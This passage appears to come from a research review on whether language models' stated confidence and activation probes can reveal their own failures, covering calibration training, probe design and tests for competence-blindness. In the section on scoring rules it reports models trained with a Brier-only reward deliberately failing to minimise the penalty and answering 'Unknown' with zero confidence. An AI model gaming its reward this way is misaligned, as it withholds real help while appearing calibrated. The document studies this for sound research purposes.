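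The average τ was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Both values are slightly above chance, but a small positive τ doesn't require any self-knowledge. If one model fails every question and always responds no, τ depends entirely on the other model and is positive if that model responds yes more often to questions it gets right. It can do that just from how hard the questions look. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, τ vanished on every benchmark except the easier mathematics one.

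They also calculated what τ would have been if the models' signals were just as informative but shared no difficulty scale. To do this, they shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its confidence on each question paired with its result. This generally gave a much higher τ than the real data, so almost all of the link between confidence and success came from judgements that the models shared.

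A model's overall share of yes answers was only weakly related to its accuracy, so combining its individual answers did little to show how capable it was. The share seemed to reflect a general tendency to say yes more than ability, since models that said yes unusually often to general-knowledge questions tended to do the same in mathematics.

Other models' answers can even be a better guide to a model's success than its own. Moran and Whiting took one model of middling accuracy and confidence for each benchmark, or two for general knowledge, and asked it each question 20 times with random sampling. Here are the AUROCs for predicting which general-knowledge questions Claude 3 Haiku would get right:

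| Model | Its own share of yes answers | Average answer of all the models | Simple classifier reading the question and the model's reasoning about its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |

The average answer of all the models did better in six of seven such comparisons, and the seventh was nearly a tie. Averaging over many models also cancels their individual errors, so this doesn't prove that the model has no private information about itself. But asking a range of models is a better way to predict whether Claude 3 Haiku will succeed than asking Claude 3 Haiku.

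### Solving before reporting

On the easier mathematics benchmark, τ averaged 0.072 and did not shrink when the models were equally accurate. The effect came from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model (one trained to work through problems in writing before answering). These pairs had a median τ of 0.129, while pairs of two reasoning models or two ordinary models showed no significant effect.

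The reasoning models often started solving the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting counted a response as a solution attempt if it had at least three of five signs, such as numbered steps, words like "substitute" and a length of more than 120 words. The rule is rough, and they had no correct labels to test it against, but they describe the difference between the two kinds of model as large.

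A user may reasonably not care where the confidence comes from, and some researchers count this behaviour as a real skill of reasoning models. But confidence that requires an attempt takes about as much computation as an answer, so it can't help decide whether to make the attempt. It also depends on the model being able to recognize a failed attempt. A calculation that goes wrong may produce a contradiction, but a misremembered date usually looks like a correct one.

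### Objections to the yes-or-no test

Moran and Whiting set the temperature to zero for their main comparison, so each model gave its single most likely answer. A model that leans slightly toward yes then gives the same answer as one that is almost certain, which could hide individuated knowledge that a percentage would reveal. They chose yes-or-no answers because models use percentages differently, which would make comparisons between them less reliable. The 20 random samples per question partly make up for the lost detail, but only for the few models they sampled.

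Withholding help may also have made some questions ambiguous or impossible to answer. A model can't accurately estimate its chance of answering correctly when the question is unclear.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that models' confidence ratings, given on a five-point scale, were a weak signal of what they knew. The study asked eight models, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning, about 100 famous and 100 obscure subjects, and showed each model a document with a false answer. For the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to how famous the subject was (a correlation of −0.005) but slightly higher when the model had known the fact before seeing the document (a correlation of 0.134). Knowing the fact beforehand accounted for about 2% of the variation in confidence.

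This is weak evidence of individuated knowledge, though Jeripity Venkata, replying to Moran and Whiting, interprets it as modest evidence. The correlation pools many models and questions, so it could arise because most of the models knew the same few obscure facts and found them easy. The models also gave their ratings after reasoning step by step, when they may already have recalled the answer. The study would have needed to compare models on the same question to show individuated knowledge.

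The study helps answer the objection about temperature. For GPT-4o, lower confidence was strongly associated with accepting the false document, and the correlation was almost the same at temperature 0 (−0.726) and temperature 1 (−0.735). One problem with the five-point scale is that Gemini chose the top rating 91% of the time.

### Earlier evidence of self-knowledge

Some earlier experiments were more encouraging. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models' answer probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the options were in the right format. They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer. These results show that a model's confidence can be related to its success, but a model could produce them just by being good at estimating how difficult questions are.

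*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model could, even when the second model had trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues called this "privileged access". In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it then described its own code as insecure without having trained on any such descriptions.

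These experiments test behaviour, though, and a model could predict its own habits without being able to predict its mistakes. Newer evidence suggests that self-prediction is limited without special training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine tests, such as whether they would give in when a user disagreed. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself produced equally good predictions. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but the improvement did not carry over broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour.

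Part of the explanation may be that a model recognises a name separately from recalling facts about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes earlier work in which the mechanism for judging whether a model knows a person or thing appears to operate apart from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. A familiar name could then raise confidence even when the model doesn't have the fact in question. Jeripity Venkata's results across famous and obscure subjects fit this account for some models. GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with a subject's fame (0.31) than with whether the model had known the fact (0.21).

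*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that most models predicted their own success on practical tasks better than chance, but all the models were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, except among the Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks, even though evidence of trouble should have been building up.

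### Confidence as a trait of the model

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) gives an extreme example of models expressing confidence that doesn't match their ability. Six models had to match short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" with the three people who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. The accuracy and confidence figures below are for the basic version of the task, where guessing would get a third of the matches right. The last column also includes three versions with added context or instructions.

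| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The most confident model was the least accurate. Average confidence varied widely between models, but each model's ratings stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a rating depended mostly on which model gave it. Three models made more errors when they gave higher confidence ratings.

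The choice of texts may explain much of the low accuracy and the negative correlations. There were only three texts, and the youngest writer's was the most formal, so a model that associated formal writing with older writers would repeatedly be confident and wrong. The study contains no claim about how often this happens with other texts.

DeepSeek V4 also gave the most self-critical explanations. After learning the right answers, it used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations, many more than any other model. A model's fluent explanation of its own mistake is therefore poor evidence that it can judge its own reliability.

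Comparing the two OpenAI models suggests that developers can change how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-4o's average confidence was 60 percentage points above its accuracy, while for GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later, the gap was 1 point. GPT-4o never refused to guess, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous text. The study gives deliberate training as a likely reason for these differences, though it has no direct evidence of how OpenAI trained either model.

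### How a scoring rule prices confidence

When training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident mistake scores the same as a hesitant one, so training doesn't reward the model for expressing doubt. A proper scoring rule changes this by giving the best expected score for reporting the probability the model actually assigns to being right.

The Brier score, used earlier to evaluate signals, is such a rule. If a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of q, its expected penalty is:

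p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.57 at a stated confidence of 90% and 0.21 at a stated confidence of 30%.

But the penalty alone rewards deliberate failure, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence has a penalty of 0, which is better than 0.21. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds 1 point for a correct answer. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which increases with p. The paper proves that this reward favours both giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly.

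The relative size of the two parts matters. The table shows the expected reward for a model that tries its best and states its confidence honestly. In every row, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 1 point for a right answer, minus the penalty | 0.09 | 0.64 |
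| 1 point for a right answer, minus twice the penalty | −0.12 | 0.48 |

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn to exploit the weaker designs. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. With twice the penalty, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, whatever their difficulty, and barely changed on two other datasets. On the fourth, which had questions about supplied passages, accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, as the table would suggest. It was 9.6% on hard questions, compared with 21.0% for a model trained only to be correct, and 53.0% on easy questions, compared with 62.7%. The single penalty caused no comparable loss on any of the four datasets.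 Near the end of some runs with a badly designed reward, the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but unhelpful.

### Whether the training carries over to new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the needed passages from two thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

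| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the training task, calibration error nearly disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration and discrimination also improved on new tasks. Part of this improvement came from asking the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that step, calibration error on new tasks was 0.26 instead of 0.21. The reward mattered more than the request for analysis, since the error of the model trained only on correctness stayed at 0.39 when it was given the same request.

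An average calibration error of 0.21 is still large. The trained model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should total no more than 100%, but on new tasks the total often exceeded that. Damani and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Results are weaker when the training questions are all mathematics. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward in this setting. The table compares each model's results on new tasks, mostly outside mathematics, before and after training. The studies used different sets of tasks.

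| Study | Model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

Calibration error fell much more than discrimination improved. A model can produce this result by lowering all its confidence scores. If it is right half the time and always gives 95% confidence, its calibration error is 0.45. Always giving 60% would cut the error to 0.10, but the scores still couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

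Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces, and they prove that the more rarely a model uses a value, the less training changes how often it uses that value. Before training, the models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their responses were wrong. Low values therefore got little reinforcement, and training mostly moved the model between a few high ones. In one run with Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. However, the trained model's average AUROC on eight mathematics tests was higher than the original model's (0.82 compared with 0.72).

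The trained model's confidence also fell too little on harder tasks. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A user who saw only the confidence would have had little idea how much worse the model was doing.

To fix this, the researchers add a round of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the success rate is 30%, the target is 65% for a right response and 15% for a wrong one. The researchers use equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the model gets plenty of practice stating low confidence. It learns what confidence to state from all the responses, but learns to reason only from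 the right ones.

This made average confidence a better guide to the model's accuracy on a whole task. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across eight mathematics datasets and from 0.51 to 0.73 across eight other datasets. In the second group, calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Lee and Lee's method, which also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning, produced a similar pattern. Compared with the plain Brier reward, it lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error on new tasks from 0.22 to 0.17 and raised its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69.

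The higher correlation between confidence and accuracy is the best evidence so far that training can help a model report when it is failing at a whole task. But it doesn't show that the model has learned about its own ability in particular, because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. Calibration error and AUROC have the same limitation, since each describes one model at a time. Researchers could settle this by applying Moran and Whiting's pairwise comparison to two equally accurate models with this training, on questions where their confidence differs.

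## Probes that read confidence from internal activations

A model's activations can contain information about its chance of answering correctly that is missing from its stated confidence. *No Answer Needed* tested six language models on trivia questions. The models' stated confidence predicted whether their answers were correct with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64, while probes that read their activations before the models answered reached 0.73 to 0.83.

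In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) argue that there is no such information to find. They tested one of those six models, DeepSeek R1 32B, on 270 questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 when it answered immediately and 0.88 after long reasoning, so they concluded that reliable confidence appears only once the model has explored possible answers in writing. But they tested what the model wrote, not its activations. In *No Answer Needed*, on questions about which country a city is in, the same model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58, while the probe had an AUROC of 0.88.

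### Training a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a sigmoid. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) gives the usual formula, here for a probe that detects hard problems:

P(hard) = σ(w · h + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here, h is the activations, w is the weights, and b is a constant. With activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 1.2 and −0.8, and a constant of −0.3, the total is 1.1 and the output is 0.75. Real probes have thousands of weights. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

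The researcher also has to choose which layer and token to read activations from. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, train a probe for every layer and each of the last few tokens of the prompt, then keep the one that works best on questions they set aside. *No Answer Needed* uses a simpler method. It subtracts the average activations for questions the model answered incorrectly from the average for those it answered correctly, and scores a new question by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. This method needs little data, since 2,560 questions worked as well as 48,540.

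An output of 0.75 from a probe for right answers means that about three quarters of the training questions with similar activations had the label "right". That figure depends on the mix of training questions. If half of them had right answers, and the model then moves to work where it succeeds 10% of the time, the true probability falls to 0.25 if nothing else changes, but the probe will still return 0.75.

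A probe trained on labels that mark the system's answers as right or wrong can predict that an answer is wrong, and those labels come from a standard outside the system. So neither the probe's formula nor its training prevents it from showing the system's incompetence.

### Hard for people or hard for this model

The same procedure gives a different signal if the labels record how hard people find each question. Suppose people and a model both solve 90% of algebra questions and 20% of geometry questions, but the model solves only 10% of calendar puzzles that 90% of people get right. Good probes for human success and for the model's success would give nearly the same readings on algebra and geometry. On calendar puzzles, the probe for human success would return 0.90 and the probe for the model's success would return 0.10. An engineer couldn't tell which probe they had built from a test set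 without calendar puzzles.

A perfect probe for human difficulty would in fact be competence-blind, since a question is equally hard for people whichever model is reading it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same competition mathematics problems, which had difficulty ratings based on students' results. The table shows the rank correlation between each probe's predictions and its labels. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning.

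| Model | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Probes can read human difficulty much more easily, partly because it shows in the wording. A simple model given only which words each problem contained reached 0.72 to 0.74. Some of the decline in the last column may come from the labels, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem, and a model that solves most problems leaves few differences to rank.

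The weaker-looking probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human ratings did at every reasoning level. The researchers also used such probes to choose among five models and reasoning settings for each problem, picking the one with the highest predicted success after subtracting a penalty for cost. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the best option's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. The method compares readings from different probes, so their levels must carry some information about how good each option is, though much of that information could come from average success rates in training.

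Labels can also come from other language models. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. The best correlation was 0.88 for student-based ratings of competition problems and 0.58 for grade-school problems rated by other models' results. This comparison is rough because the problems differ as well as the labels. But as reinforcement learning improved one small model, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model-based difficulty became less accurate.

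*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trains probes on four models to predict the "difficulty" of each problem, which it defines as the length of a Qwen model's answer. The correlations are 0.77 to 0.79. Because the label is the same for all four models and doesn't depend on correctness, the probe readings don't measure each model's own chance of success.

### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It works like this:

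1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both texts.
2. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" text. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe that gives the two texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, using the loss (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

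The first term pushes the probabilities to sum to one. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the second term is included because a probe could otherwise output 0.5 and 0.5 for every input.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
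| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

An even split is the right reading when the model has no idea, but its loss is 25 times that of a confident reading in either direction. The loss applies to every training pair, whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge. If the two texts in a pair differ along any direction, training can increase the probe's weights in that direction. Doubling the weights changes readings of 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.85 and 0.15, which cuts the loss from 0.09 to 0.02.

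Signs that a model lacks knowledge tend to cancel out as well. If it lacks knowledge of a whole subject and this shifts all its activations by the same amount, step 2 removes the shift. If it lacks knowledge on only some questions, the shift appears in both texts of those pairs and would raise or lower both probabilities together. Their sum would then differ from one, so training tends to adjust the weights to remove the shift's effect. The probe is left comparing "Yes" with "No", much like comparing "cat" with "dog" for a photograph of an airplane.

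Features other than truth can satisfy Burns and colleagues' constraint, though they expected few to do so. If every prompt includes somebody's opinion, exactly one of the two answers matches it, so a probe for "matches the opinion" can have as low a loss as a probe for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent unwanted feature, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" endings, but the next most prominent feature needn't be knowledge. Its method groups similar activations and normalizes within each group to remove more of these unwanted features. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that much of the performance of Burns and colleagues' method comes from the paired texts and ordinary unsupervised learning, and that the consistency term may not matter much.

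### The solvability probe

When a probe is trained with labels, its reading has a clearer meaning, but it can still differ from the model's performance. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, and called the result the model's "solvability belief". They started with 3,000 mathematics problems, removed those with telltale formats, balanced the topics, and matched the lengths of solved and unsolved problems. This left 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems.

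At their best layers, the probes were right 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose from 54% a tenth of the way through the problem text to 74% at the end. More complex probes did no better than linear ones.

The researchers found a usable direction for this belief in each dataset, but they fitted each direction separately and report no test of a probe trained on one kind of task and used on another. Their results therefore don't show that the directions were the same. The paper's description of the belief as generalizing across model families and across mathematics, code, planning and logic is broader than this evidence supports.

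Next they added a multiple of the probe's own weights to the model's activations. On hard mathematics problems that the model usually failed, this raised the average reading from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. Lowering the reading on problems the model usually solved didn't reduce accuracy.

Adding w to h always raises w · h, so the jump in the reading was guaranteed. The informative result is that nothing else changed. This doesn't count against the probe's readings on unaltered activations, but it does show that raising a confidence reading doesn't in itself raise competence. Other directions may behave differently. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a small mathematics model toward "easy" on their human-difficulty direction, its accuracy improved, apparently because it stopped repeating itself.

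Sanyal and colleagues explain the gap between confidence and performance through geometry. They measured how many directions the activations effectively spread over, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the variance along one independent direction. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, while one dominant variance gives a ratio near 1.

| Activations | Participation ratio |
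|---|---|
| Before answering, confident | 33.6 |
| Before answering, unconfident | 44.4 |
| During successful reasoning | 16.0 |
| During failed reasoning | 17.9 |

They conclude that the model has a complex system for assessment and a simpler one for execution, so a small push in the first can't redirect the second. The table may not support that conclusion, because a difference in spread is compatible with many explanations, and the paper doesn't vary the spread to see whether steering starts to work. The high ratio also doesn't mean that confidence itself is complicated. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that right and wrong answers differed mainly by a simple shift in the average activations, which a linear probe could read with an AUROC of 0.77.

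### New subjects and new tasks

How well a probe works on unfamiliar material varies widely. *No Answer Needed* trained its probes on trivia and tested them on other subjects. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had models judge whether their own programs were correct and trained probes to predict whether each judgment was right.

| Models | Training data | AUROC on similar data | AUROC on other data |
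|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.73–0.88 (cities) |
| Six models | Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.60 (grade-school mathematics) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Programming puzzles | 0.70 | 0.48 (practical programming) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Programming puzzles | 0.83 | 0.48 (practical programming) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | One programming language | 0.76 | 0.67 (another language) |

Every probe performed poorly on the practical programming tasks. Even probes trained on those tasks reached AUROCs of only 0.64 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.51 for GPT-OSS, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain the result.

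A probe can also reverse the ranking of true and false statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". In some early layers, probes that scored nearly perfectly on the plain statements had an AUROC close to zero on the negated ones, meaning that they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones.

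Changing how a model works can weaken a probe even on the same subject. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' mathematics tests, raising GPT-OSS's reasoning level from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, presumably because more of the outcome depended on reasoning that hadn't happened yet. A small neural network reading the same activations still reached 0.76, so they contained some information that the linear probe missed. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports a wider gap in models partway through their initial training, where a linear probe reached 0.58 and a larger one reached 0.79.

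Campos and colleagues also separated recognizing hard problems from telling correct and incorrect programs for the same problem apart, two abilities that a single AUROC combines. When they predicted whether programs in a new language were correct, the AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem, so the signals mostly detected which problems were hard.

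### Whether a model's own activations help

If probes mostly detect hard questions, a probe trained on another model's activations might work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, they trained one probe to predict from Llama's activations whether Llama would answer correctly, and others to predict the same thing from Qwen's and Gemma's activations on the same questions. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage.

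The models were either both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, which could hide any self-knowledge. So the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, much as Moran and Whiting did with spoken confidence. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than the other model's did, by 0.03 to 0.08 in AUROC at the best layers. The advantage grew in deeper layers, which fits the idea that the probe detects whether the model has retrieved a fact. There was no advantage in mathematics.

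The advantage on factual questions is real but small. The paper's figures imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions.

This also means the more encouraging results may not show self-knowledge. In *No Answer Needed*, a classifier that saw only the question text beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but did worse than the probe on cities, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71. The probe's advantage on cities could come from self-knowledge, or the language model's activations could represent the question better than the text classifier's input did. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes may likewise have learned what is hard for language models in general, which differs from what is hard for students. Neither study tried another language model's activations.

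Probes may be unable to detect some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors where the model has no strong association with the subject from those where it has a strong but misleading one. For example, a model trained on text that often mentions a politician alongside a certain city might wrongly give that city as the politician's birthplace. The activations for these misleading-association errors overlap with those for correct recall, just as the features for dogs overlapped with those for cats in Li and colleagues' image classifier.

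## How to test a signal for competence-blindness

A probe can rank right answers above wrong ones on trivia but do little better than chance on grade-school mathematics. One good result is therefore weak evidence that a signal would reveal an incompetent system. The six tests below check for competence-blindness directly, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The tester first has to decide which cases the signal should distinguish, such as a model before and after an update, or invoices in English and in Thai.

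### 1. Read the formula

The first test needs only pencil and paper. The evaluator writes down how the system computes the signal, lists the changes that leave the result the same, and works out what value the signal would have if every attempt failed.

| Signal | A change that leaves it the same | Reading when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability over K labels | Adding a constant to every logit | Anything from 1/K to 1 |
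| Average GRPO advantage | Adding a constant to every reward | 0, as always |
| Agreement among n samples | Replacing the right answer with a wrong one throughout | Anything from 1/n to 1 |
| Stated chance of success, trained with a Brier penalty | None that hides failure | Near 0, if the training worked |

The next step is to do the same for the training loss, looking for changes to the signal that would not change the loss. The signal passes if some range of readings means failure and training pushes the signal into that range when the system fails.

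Passing on paper proves little, since any language model that can write "10%" is able to indicate failure. Failing is more serious, but a signal that fails can still be useful, because real failures may also change the raw scores in ways that the formula preserves.

### 2. Set tasks that must fail

A tester can use tasks with no valid answer to check a signal without labelling data, because the correct reading is known in advance. In *MACEst*, Green, Rowe and Polleri (2021) trained a classifier on handwritten digits, recalibrated its confidence with standard methods, and gave it 10,000 images of random noise. On real digits, it was about 95% accurate, and its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. On noise, its confidence was lower but still above 0.5 for most images and above 0.8 for about 30%. Multiple-choice lists with no correct option can be used in the same way, and commercial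 decision models gave high probabilities on many of them.

The tester also needs solvable tasks that look similar to the impossible ones. A good signal gives clearly lower readings on the impossible tasks.

Noise looks nothing like a digit, so a signal that only detects strange inputs could pass this test and still miss failures on ordinary-looking ones. Small edits make the test harder. For a question about a document, the tester can delete the sentence that contains the answer, and delete a different sentence from the solvable version so that a missing sentence doesn't reveal which version is unsolvable.

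### 3. Damage the system

A tester can damage the system to lower its competence, then give it the same tasks. A signal that depends only on the tasks won't change, while a good one will fall with accuracy. Ways to damage the system include replacing trained weights with random numbers, storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), cutting the model's reasoning short, and removing knowledge that it relies on.

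Weight randomization became a standard check for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) randomizes a network's weights, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) tested the uncertainty of explanations, measured by how much an explanation varied between repeated runs or between separately trained copies of a network. They expected uncertainty to increase as they randomized more layers, and to be higher in a network trained on shuffled labels than in one trained on true labels. With a small network that predicts California house prices, only ensembles of separately trained copies passed consistently. With Flipout, a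 method that learns a range of values for each weight, uncertainty fell as they randomized more layers. On photographs, they mainly accepted a change in the uncertainty maps as a pass, which doesn't show that uncertainty rose.

Researchers disagree about how much such checks prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit, and a sound method then fails the check. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, its maps differed clearly from a random network's, even with a method that had failed the original check. They accept the basic idea, but both methods they tried passed their fairer version, so the check may be too easy to help choose between methods. For this reason,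 Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) keep it as one of six measures in *Don't Get Me Wrong*.

Yona and Greenfeld's objection is weaker for confidence signals. Nobody knows what a random network's saliency map should look like, but a tester can measure that network's accuracy and check whether its confidence matches it.

Random weights are also useful for checking probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) showed that a simple probe could predict whether film reviews were positive from the activations of a language model that had never been trained. It recommends randomized networks as a routine comparison, though it calls this a low bar. To check a correctness probe, an engineer could train a second probe to predict, from a randomized copy's activations, whether the original model answered correctly. If the second probe does equally well, both are probably detecting features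 of the question.

Randomizing a model completely can make the test too easy. A random classifier may split its probability almost evenly, so even softmax confidence can pass, and a random language model writes gibberish that states no confidence to check. Partial damage is more realistic. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tested confidence with smaller models, partly degraded memory, shortened reasoning and quantization. It found narrow bands where models had lost much of their ability but remained highly confident. Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than complete ignorance.

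This means that the tester should increase the damage in steps. Here are invented results for a signal with such a band:

| Damage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 88% |
| Light | 70% | 87% |
| Moderate | 45% | 84% |
| Severe | 5% | 20% |

A tester who compared only the intact and severely damaged versions would conclude that this signal passes the test, even though confidence fell by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 40.

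Users who can't change a closed model's weights can test a signal by degrading the input instead. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) did this with medical images at three levels of quality. As quality dropped, every model's accuracy fell substantially while its confidence stayed high.

It is important to check that the damage lowered accuracy. An unchanged median confidence also isn't enough to show blindness. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) reduced the frames that Gemini 2.0 Flash saw from as many as 18 to 6. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 over 300 questions, and Ortiz concludes that its confidence doesn't reflect a lack of evidence. But a fixed confidence threshold accepted only 53.7% of the answers with six frames, down from 63.7%, so confidence had fallen on some questions. The error rate among accepted answers stayed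 at about 9%, which means the threshold still limited errors.

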